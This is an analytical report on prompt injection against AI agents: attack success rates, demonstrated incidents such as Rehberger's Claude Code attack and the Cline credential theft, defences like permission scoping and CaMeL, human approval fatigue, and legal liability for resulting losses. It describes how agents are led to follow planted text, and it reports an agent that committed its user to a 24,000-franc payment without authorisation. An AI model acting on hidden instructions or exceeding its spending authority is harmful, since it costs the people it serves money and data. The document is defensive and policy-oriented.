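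A single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20 per cent. Attackers allowed 15 attempts against Terra and Luna, two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, succeeded 30.4 and 43.9 per cent of the time respectively, so a firm that chooses a smaller model to save money may accept much more risk.

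Anthropic published these comparisons with its competitors, though it did not build the benchmark alone. It tested Claude without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The attacks were also a fixed set, and Nasr and colleagues show how misleading fixed sets can be.

Anthropic's coding test comes closer to an adaptive attack. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When Claude Opus 5 reasoned before acting, 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With a detector inspecting what the model read, the figures fell to 0.18 per cent and 4 scenarios. Against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, at least one attempt succeeded in 23 scenarios without the detector and 15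 with it.

Newer models seem to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but it also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work, has also improved. OpenAI's figure of 99.79 per cent resistance for GPT-6 Astra comes from different tests, so it doesn't show which company's agent is safer.

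Some tests now record no successful prompt injections, but such a result can guarantee little. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called Auto Mode, in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. It became the default in August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios against Auto Mode, ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small number of trials.

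Rehberger's attack began with a harmless request from the user to summarise a web page. The page presented the agent with a series of small obstacles. The agent found a sensible way round each one, and the last workaround ran the attacker's code. The page never ordered the agent to do anything harmful.

By a standard statistical rule, if 720 independent runs include no successful attack, the true success rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.4 per cent. But the rule covers only attacks drawn from the same pool as those tested, and Rehberger was free to try others. His success also supports Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's view that as models learn to ignore hidden instructions, attackers will switch to misrepresenting the circumstances.

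### What repeated attempts add

Emails cost little to send, so an attacker can make many attempts. If each has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Real attempts are not independent, and published figures show how much difference this makes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a late 2025 model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The other rows come from the Opus 5 system card. The last column is calculated from the result for one attempt.

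| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2% | 3% |

Measured success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an agent might be defenceless in one situation out of 100 and invulnerable in the other 99. The average success rate would be 1 per cent, but repeated attempts would never succeed in those 99 situations.

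Repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success, however. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular model, setting, attacker and number of attempts. When VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures in June 2026, only Anthropic showed how its results changed with the number of attempts.

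If the furniture maker received 50 skilfully written hostile emails in a year, each with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 per cent. With five such emails it would be 1 per cent. The firm cannot learn from any system card which figure is closer to the truth, because the number of attacks depends on criminals and not on the model.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life because a real attacker does not know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures make detection more likely. This is a fair point about an attack on one firm, provided that somebody reads the logs, but it is weaker when an attacker writes to many firms. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, one email sent to 10,000 firms would work against 20 on average. At €20,000 each, the attacker would collect €400,000, and each firm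 would see only one odd message. The attacker could also buy the same agent and practise on it in private.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most publicly known attacks on commercial agents are demonstrations, including Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, PromptArmor's on Claude Cowork, and the bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak company data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Such demonstrations prove that an attack works on a product people use, but not that any criminal has used it.

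Other cases involved real misuse but no proven loss. In July 2025, someone inserted a hostile prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the release and said that no customer's resources were harmed. The attacker had tampered with the product itself rather than leaving text for an agent to find. The same month, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers in which academics had hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise the work, so the technique is evidently easy enough for people with no criminal background.

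An incident in February 2026 did more harm. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that strangers submit about its software. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, published a way to hijack the sorting agent through such a report and obtain the credentials Cline used to release updates. Days later, someone released an unauthorised update, apparently with credentials stolen this way, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The update installed another, legitimate AI agent without permission, but the intruder could have made it install something far worse.

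The deletion of PocketOS's databases does not belong on this list, because better resistance to prompt injection would not have saved them.

Public evidence about the techniques criminals use comes mostly from the companies they attack. OpenAI, for example, has described attempted data theft and social engineering. Public reports of thefts like the furniture maker's are much harder to find. Such thefts remain a realistic danger because each step has worked in tests, but nobody can yet say how common they are.

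### What low recorded losses can show

The low number of recorded thefts is some evidence that the present risk is limited. If criminals could easily empty every bank account connected to an agent, some victims would have noticed and complained. For now, many thieves may find it easier to deceive people with methods they already know. Many firms also follow the advice to keep agents away from money, which protects them however vulnerable the model is to prompt injection.

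A firm can easily record a theft by prompt injection as ordinary invoice fraud. Theft of information is even harder to notice, because the owner still has a copy. Companies also have little reason to publicise an attack that the law does not require them to report.

Evidence from a small number of firms is also a weak guide to what will happen when many more use agents. Suppose that 1,000 firms connect agents to their bank accounts and none reports a theft in a year. By the same statistical rule as before, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent a year, which would mean 3,000 thefts if a million firms did the same. If firms recognised only one theft in ten, the rate could be as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 thefts. Both figures assume that criminals' interest stays constant, but a million connected accounts would attract far more interest than a thousand.

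Prompt injection attacks may surge after some years, as SQL injection attacks did, or fade if models improve faster than criminals adapt. Recorded losses so far are consistent with either outcome, so a regulator that waits for clearer loss data will decide after agents are already connected to other systems.

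## How well limits on permissions work and what they cost

A firm can limit the damage from each successful attack on its agent even if it cannot find out how often attacks will succeed. Security engineers call the principle least privilege, which means that a program should have only the access its task requires. Permission scoping applies this principle to AI agents by using ordinary software that the model cannot override to restrict what the agent can read and do.

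The furniture maker's agent started with far more access than it needed. The firm could restrict it in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

### Limits on an agent that pays invoices

The simplest limit is to remove the tools and data an agent does not need. An agent that only pays invoices does not need to delete files or browse the web, and it could read a folder of invoices instead of the whole mailbox. An attacker who hijacks it then has less to steal and fewer ways to do harm, while the agent can still do every job the firm meant to give it.

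*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this by running an agent on seL4, an operating system core designed for high security. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, and the agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to deceive. Attacks on the banking and messaging tasks succeeded 46 to 49 per cent of the time when the agent could use every tool, and 6 to 7 per cent of the time when the operating system enforced least privilege, which limits an agent to the tools its task needs. Removing tools cannot stop an attack that uses only those the task needs. The theft from the furniture maker is an example, because the agent needs the payment tool to pay invoices.

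Under the privilege-drop rule that David C cites, an agent keeps only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so it loses a tool at the moment the tool becomes dangerous. If the agent opens twenty emails, it is limited to the privileges of the least trusted sender, because any of the twenty could influence what it does next. Even the real timber supplier has no right to order payments from the furniture maker's account, so the agent can never pay an invoice it has read.

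A list of approved payees and a spending cap, as in the payment rule proposed for the furniture maker, let the agent keep its payment tool. If the firm takes on thirty suppliers a year and the bookkeeper spends ten minutes confirming each one by phone, the checks take five hours a year. A daily cap reduces the losses that the list cannot prevent, but only if someone reads the bank statements and notices the theft. At €5,000 a day, an attack that goes unnoticed for ten working days could cost €50,000.

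Payment limits don't protect information, which an attacker can copy all at once. A firm can protect it by blocking the agent's network access except to a list of permitted addresses. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes such a system for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. A separate program holds the agents' passwords and adds them to permitted requests, so a hijacked agent has no passwords to reveal. The sandbox around each agent adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes 20 to 40 per cent longer. Maiti, an executive in the industry, reports on only one company, but delays this small would barely affect office work.

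Upkeep is a bigger burden, because websites change their network addresses and staff keep needing exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring. An isolated agent can still leak data through any address it is allowed to reach, so an agent that emails suppliers also needs a list of approved recipients.

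### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

All these limits treat the agent as a single unit that becomes untrustworthy once it has read a hostile email. Simon Willison proposed splitting it instead into two models, one that can act and one that reads. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Applied to the bookkeeper's morning request, the steps are:

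1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It never sees an email.
2. The planning model writes a short program: fetch the new emails, extract the supplier, amount and account number from each invoice, and pay.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches an email, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the details requested.
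4. The software records where each detail came from. Anything calculated from an email keeps its label as email data.
5. Before each action, the software checks a policy that someone wrote in advance. The furniture maker's policy might allow payments only to account numbers from the firm's own supplier records.

The hostile email can still fool the second model into returning the thief's account number. But it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the email. The software blocks the payment because the account number came from an email.

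Without the policy in the last step, the program would pay the thief, because the plan was always to pay the account named in the invoice. Fixing the plan in advance stops an attacker from turning a request for an out-of-office reply into a letter of resignation, but it does not ensure that the details the plan relies on are true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that when attackers planted false data instead of instructions, 23.1 per cent of attacks got past CaMeL with its normal policies, and none got past a stricter mode.

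### What CaMeL and later systems cost

In tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks that rely on planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate tasks to each other. In their tests, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent succeeded when each agent used it, even with no policies enabled.

It also prevents agents from finishing some of their legitimate tasks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against adaptive attacks on five models. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks. Its policy checks cause much of this drop. Switching them on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*. CaMeL is also considerably slower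 than simpler defences, as *ToolFence* (2026) found, because the planning model has to write a whole program.

The checks that protect the furniture maker's money would therefore reduce its agent's usefulness the most. Later systems suggest that this loss can be made smaller. Garby and colleagues built an agent that always enforces its policies, and it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with the checks off. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Ma and colleagues found that two other systems, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, while ROPE accepts a sensitive input, such as a payee, only if it can trace it back to the user. Some of the researchers who made this comparison also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

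Software filters that look for hostile text did worse on both counts. One, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 per cent of the adaptive ones. PIGuard and a similar filter also cut task completion by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text the agent needed.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one system hands work to another. In one demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which used three agents all running CaMeL, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated it as data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its order to the third agent, which treated the whole order as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy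 sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in their tests, and it caused fewer tasks to fail as the models improved.

Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. If a program changes a value because of a secret, such as an account balance, CaMeL marks the new value as secret too. But it does not mark a value that the program leaves unchanged because of the secret, although an outsider who sees the value can learn about the secret in either case. These gaps are ordinary programming faults that engineers can find and repair, whereas no comparable repair exists for the model's susceptibility to deception.

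### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one version of a more general approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that follow, at least in part, the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
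|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request that the designers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Changing course in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Any detail that does not fit the permitted answers |
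| Dual LLM | One model acts without reading outside text, and another reads without acting | Decisions that depend on understanding the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Later answers that depend on the user's exact wording |

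Several of these patterns let an attacker influence the content of an action but not change which action the agent takes. If the bookkeeper asks an agent to send the day's schedule to the owner, a hostile calendar entry cannot make it write to anyone else, but can alter what the owner reads. The map-reduce pattern is stricter. If the agent has to collect the month's invoices and forward them to the firm's accountant, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The most an attacker can do is get a hostile file mistaken for an invoice and forwarded, and they could get a file forwarded anyway by sending a real invoice.

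The patterns work by making agents less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can provide reliable guarantees while it runs on the current kind of model. A seller who follows their advice would offer, for example, an invoice agent and a calendar agent instead of one assistant that does everything.

### People who approve without checking

Many products instead ask the user for approval before the agent does anything risky. This preserves the agent's full range of abilities and would stop most attacks if users read every request carefully, but evidence from 2026 suggests that they do not.

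Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

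Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, about six in ten would still get through.

People supervise agents better when they see fewer requests in plainer language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these. The study involved no attacker, and some participants may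 have welcomed the extra help, since 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport.

Yan also tested whether standing rules would help. A second group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time, which postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on each action individually. Overall, the second group blocked only about 40 per cent of unrequested actions.

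*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the action had automatic approval, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of permission requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

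Users are also slow to suspect an agent they have chosen to work with. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed an attack, and technical experts did worse than others in some tasks. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

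A request to confirm a supplier's new bank account can meet both conditions, because it holds up the payment and one telephone call settles it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an approval screen should restate what the user wanted and show what the action will lead to in combination with others. This matters when an agent edits a spreadsheet that another program uses to pay suppliers. A user will probably approve a change to one cell, but may telephone the supplier if the screen shows that the change will send Friday's €20,000 to an account the firm has never used.

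Figures from Claude Code are consistent with this. Users approve 97 per cent of individual commands but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which come up less often and describe what it intends to do.

Automatic reviewers do not get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment its automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers faced. The check judges each action without seeing the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot reach it directly. But it is itself a model, and Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code succeeded despite it. An earlier version also missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The check is therefore a good substitute for a tired human reviewer but a poor one for a list of approved accounts, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review where the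 stakes are high.

### How much access people actually grant

Limits on permissions protect only the people who use them, and many people remove them. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off. In June 2026, about half of the people who used the agent from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. These users are mostly programmers, who may be more confident or more impatient than, say, a bookkeeper.

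Businesses can be careless too. At the healthcare technology company, Maiti found 12 passwords for outside services exposed in one agent's settings file, and a second agent's stored passwords were readable by any program on the same machine. The company handles hospital data and had staff whose job was to look for such mistakes, while the furniture maker has nobody to do so.

Agent products do not always let users set a sensible limit. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which ran a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had chosen the setting "Needs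 approval". Claude Cowork had no control for withdrawing a session's access to a folder. The companies may have changed these details since, but the products generally left users to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or adjust.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research prototypes and found that none fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on AI.

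Most of the protection therefore has to come from a product's default settings. A bookkeeper who would never think of writing a payment rule will probably keep a default one if it seldom gets in the way. Laws that require safe defaults also rely on people keeping them.

### Genuine information in an email

The most serious objection to strict isolation is that emails often contain true information that an agent should act on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian illustrate this with a travel refund that the head of department has approved. If a system prevents anything in an email from influencing the agent's actions, the agent will ignore a real approval as well as a forged one. The employee does not get the refund, and someone has to do by hand the work the firm bought the agent for.

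Defenders of isolation can reply that many tasks never need this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the choice and order of an email and calendar assistant's actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text. A user who asks the assistant to tell colleagues about a holiday has already decided what should happen. The assistant needs to look up addresses, but it doesn't need to change the plan because of anything in an incoming email.

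A firm can often check the information against records that an attacker cannot write to. If the head of department records approvals in the expenses system, the agent can look there when it receives the email and pay only if it finds a matching entry. The furniture maker can do the same with its supplier records. This works for facts recorded elsewhere, but a customer's complaint or a supplier's offer of a discount may exist only in the email.

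Results from Ma and colleagues help show where the objection applies. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as "pay the bill in this file". The most open requests also leave the action to someone else's text, such as "do everything on my to-do list" at a given web address. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3 per cent of the fully specified tasks, 63.9 per cent of those with open details, and 87.5 per cent of those with an open action.

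Progent, ROPE and a third system, DRIFT, kept the attack success rate at or below 11 per cent in all three groups. But on many of the most open tasks, Progent and DRIFT did so by giving the agent read-only access. An agent with only that access to a to-do list is safe from hijacking but cannot carry out the tasks on it.

The bookkeeper's instruction to pay whatever is due belongs in the middle group, because the user has chosen the action and the emails supply the details. The firm already has the account number, which is the most dangerous of these details, and can check the amount against the original order, so the agent rarely has to rely on a stranger for anything important.

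### Which tasks can bear the limits

Limits cause little inconvenience when the user can say in advance what the agent may do and can check the important facts elsewhere. Paying known suppliers, filing documents, reordering stock and sending a schedule to a manager all meet both conditions. With a list of approved accounts, the furniture maker's agent still handles almost every invoice, though the firm spends a few hours a year on telephone calls and makes some payments late.

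Limits can also work for many small decisions, even when each one depends on what a stranger writes. A shop might let an agent refund up to €30 per customer based on an emailed complaint, and cap the total refunded each day. The shop then knows the most it could lose in a day, however many customers lie to the agent.

Confidential information is harder to protect because a firm cannot cap the losses at a small amount. An agent that reads both customer records and strangers' emails needs strict limits on where it can send anything. If it reports only to its user, these limits barely interfere with its work. If it corresponds with outsiders all day, the firm must either check each message or accept that a hijacked agent could put a customer's details in one.

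Limits on permissions nearly remove the reason to use an agent when it has to take large, varied actions based on what outsiders tell it. An agent that negotiates contracts by email cannot fix its plan before it reads the other side's offer, and one that does whatever a colleague's message asks cannot select its tools before reading the message. Either agent could still read everything and propose what to do, leaving the decision to a person. This is worthwhile when the reading takes hours and the decision takes a minute, as might happen with a long contract. If checking a proposal takes as long as doing the job, the firm gains nothing from the agent unless the firm removes the limits.

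## Who should bear the loss when an attack succeeds

When an attack gets past an agent's limits, or succeeds after a firm has removed them, the thief should in principle repay the stolen money. But police seldom find people who steal by email, and a court judgment against a thief who has spent the money is worth little.

A loss stays where it first falls unless a legal rule moves it. In the running example, it falls on the furniture maker, which has sent €20,000 to a thief and still owes its timber supplier the same amount, since paying the wrong person does not settle a debt. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that leaving losses where they fall is also a policy choice. It makes victims responsible for avoiding harm and gives everyone else little reason to prevent it.

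### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to put each loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, whom Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but no others.

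Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 firms use the same agent and thieves steal €20,000 from 100 of them every year, or €2 million in all. A firm could prevent this by paying a consultant €500 a year to restrict its agent, but its expected loss is only €200 a year, so it doesn't hire one. The seller could build the same restriction into the product for €200,000 a year, but it gains nothing by doing so if the firms bear the losses. Making the seller bear them would give it a reason to add the restriction, which would then save it a net €1.8 million a year.

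In theory, the firms could jointly pay the seller to add the restriction. Economists have long observed that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the cheapest precaution no matter who the law made bear the loss. Herbosch doubts that this works for AI agents, because experiments have not adequately confirmed the theory and unpredictable software is hard to bargain over. Ten thousand small firms that don't know each other are also unlikely to organize such a deal.

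In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that a court decide only which party was better placed to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on the answer. The court has less to decide than in negligence, where it must work out the answer itself. Both abilities matter. A bookkeeper who has read the seller's help page, for example, knows that the model can be fooled but cannot retrain it.

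American courts have sometimes reasoned this way about ordinary email fraud. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a thief broke into the email accounts of both a buyer and a seller and sent the buyer false bank details. A federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer, because the buyer had the better chance to discover the fraud and could have telephoned to check the details.

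### What each party controls

An AI agent involves more parties than a truck sale, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How well the model resists attacks | See everything that customers have connected to it |
| Seller of the agent | Default permissions, approval screens and logs | Retrain a model it licenses from another company |
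| Deployer | Which accounts and data the agent can reach, and whether the limits stay on | Judge or improve the model |
| User | The task, and the reply to each approval request | See text hidden in an email |
| Outsider, such as the timber supplier | Almost nothing | Know that an agent is involved |

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud company that hosts the model to the parties that might be liable. It also raises the question of who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model, which anyone can download. The developer of an open model cannot update or withdraw copies that other people run, so the seller or the deployer is the better candidate to bear many of those losses.

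Who is best placed to prevent the theft depends on the details of the furniture maker's story. Suppose the seller licensed its model from a separate developer, and the hostile email used a technique that had been public for a year. Rival models resist the technique, and the developer has trained a better model but still supplies the old one to this seller. The developer should bear this loss, because one update would have protected every customer, while the customers could have protected themselves only by inspecting each email.

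Now suppose the model was as resistant as any on the market and the attack technique was new, but the seller had shipped the agent with permission to pay any account. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. In this case the bank's system reported a mismatch, but the seller had not programmed the agent to stop, so the payment went ahead. The seller should bear the loss because a few lines of ordinary software would have prevented the theft, even though no known training would have.

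In another version, the seller's default settings held every payment to a new account until a person approved it. The owner of the furniture firm switched the setting off because the delays were annoying, after being shown a warning about what could happen. The firm should bear the loss, because nobody was better placed to prevent it. The same would be true if the bookkeeper had approved the new account without telephoning the supplier, because employers normally answer for mistakes their employees make at work.

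Many real thefts will combine these failures, and a court could then divide the loss by percentage. Dividing the loss can weaken each party's incentive to prevent it, however. Suppose a €12,000 precaution would prevent a €20,000 loss. The precaution is worth taking, but if the seller and the firm each expect to pay half the loss, each would save only €10,000 by taking it, so neither will. Dividing the loss works better when each party has its own cheap precaution to take.

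Presuming that the seller is liable would be simpler than dividing the loss by percentages. The seller would bear the loss unless it showed that the developer had supplied a substandard model or that the deployer had knowingly removed a limit. Small sellers might not be able to pay, which is one reason to require insurance.

### Informed deployers and unaware victims

Herbosch starts by distinguishing people who chose to use an agent from people who did not. A business that relies on an agent can check its output, restrict the agent or do without it. If the law compensated such a business for every loss, the business would have less reason to be careful. Herbosch argues that in an ideal market, developers would only need to tell these customers the truth about their products, and the customers would pick the better one.

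Developers cannot fully predict their own systems, so they cannot fully inform anyone about them. Herbosch therefore favours making developers of complex agents strictly liable to their customers, with damages reduced in proportion to the customer's own responsibility. The more a customer knows about an agent's limits, the more care it has to take. Developers would then have a reason to explain their products well, because doing so would reduce what they owe.

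People harmed by an agent they did not know about should have a claim against both its developer and its deployer. Herbosch's examples of such people include a patient whose doctor relies on an AI reading of a scan and a cyclist hit by a partly automated car. Making them bear the loss achieves nothing, because they cannot avoid a danger they are unaware of. The deployer would still be liable only if it was at fault, but in simple cases where it had all the relevant information, the result would come close to strict liability.

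Like Ramakrishnan, Herbosch worries that full liability could discourage agents that also benefit people who don't pay for them, and suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover some of the cost.

The argument is convincing for unaware victims, such as the timber supplier or a customer whose address leaks. Whether it holds for the furniture maker depends on what counts as information. If a paragraph on a help page made a deployer "informed", sellers could move most losses to their customers by publishing warnings that almost nobody reads. Information should shift a loss only if it reached the person making the decision and they could act on it, as with the screen in the last version of the theft.

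### Classifying the agent's harmful step

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) divides responsibility according to how the user and the agent worked together. In its central example, a real case, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He could not afford it, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

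Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who sets a goal and leaves the contractor to choose the means is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. A general request for meetings did not authorise a five-figure payment, so the companies that let the agent make such commitments without capping its spending or requiring confirmation may be liable. The user might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend.

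A court would classify the harmful step by asking four questions of the agent's logs:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation?

The contractor comparison applies if the step was a means to the user's goal. Yao calls it autonomous drift if the agent had replaced that goal with another, and would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. If a company controlled the logs and failed to keep proper ones, the court would assume the facts least favorable to that company.

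Yao does not discuss prompt injection, and the questions give odd results when an attacker is involved. The bookkeeper told the agent to pay whatever was due, and paying what looks like an invoice is a means to that goal. The furniture maker would therefore have to argue about permissions and missing confirmations. When OpenAI's test agent sent a letter of resignation instead of an out-of-office reply, the step had nothing to do with the user's goal, which suggests drift and therefore strict liability. The model has the same weakness in both cases, but the rule would depend on which message the attacker chose, and the victim would have a harder claim if the attacker imitated routine business.

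The framework's practical demands are more useful. Yao would require sellers to obtain confirmation before any major financial commitment and to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. These records would show which version of the theft took place.

### How contracts move losses

A contract has usually divided the loss before any court applies these theories. Sellers' terms commonly make the customer responsible for what the agent does and cap the seller's liability, often at a year's fees. If the furniture maker pays €600 a year for its agent, such a cap would leave it at least €19,400 short. The seller's own contract with the model's developer may contain a similar cap.

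Some contract terms go further and require the customer to reimburse the seller for claims by other people. A small firm could then have to pay for a developer's mistake.

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, argues for allocating these losses by contract. He asks who should answer when an agent makes a mistake "because of a prompt injection attack" and costs a third party money, and he doubts that ordinary users should bear all such risks. He proposes that AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an agent. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation and offer a hospital much less, because more can go wrong in a hospital. Companies could compete on these terms, and customers would know in advance what they would receive. In return, developers would get protection from tort claims.

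Assigning the loss by contract would let a seller and a business customer know who pays without a trial. But customers would need to be able to judge the terms, and software buyers today can rarely change them. Ball would let legislators set minimum standards for these contracts, as they do for insurance contracts, and require developers to publish basic information about their models.

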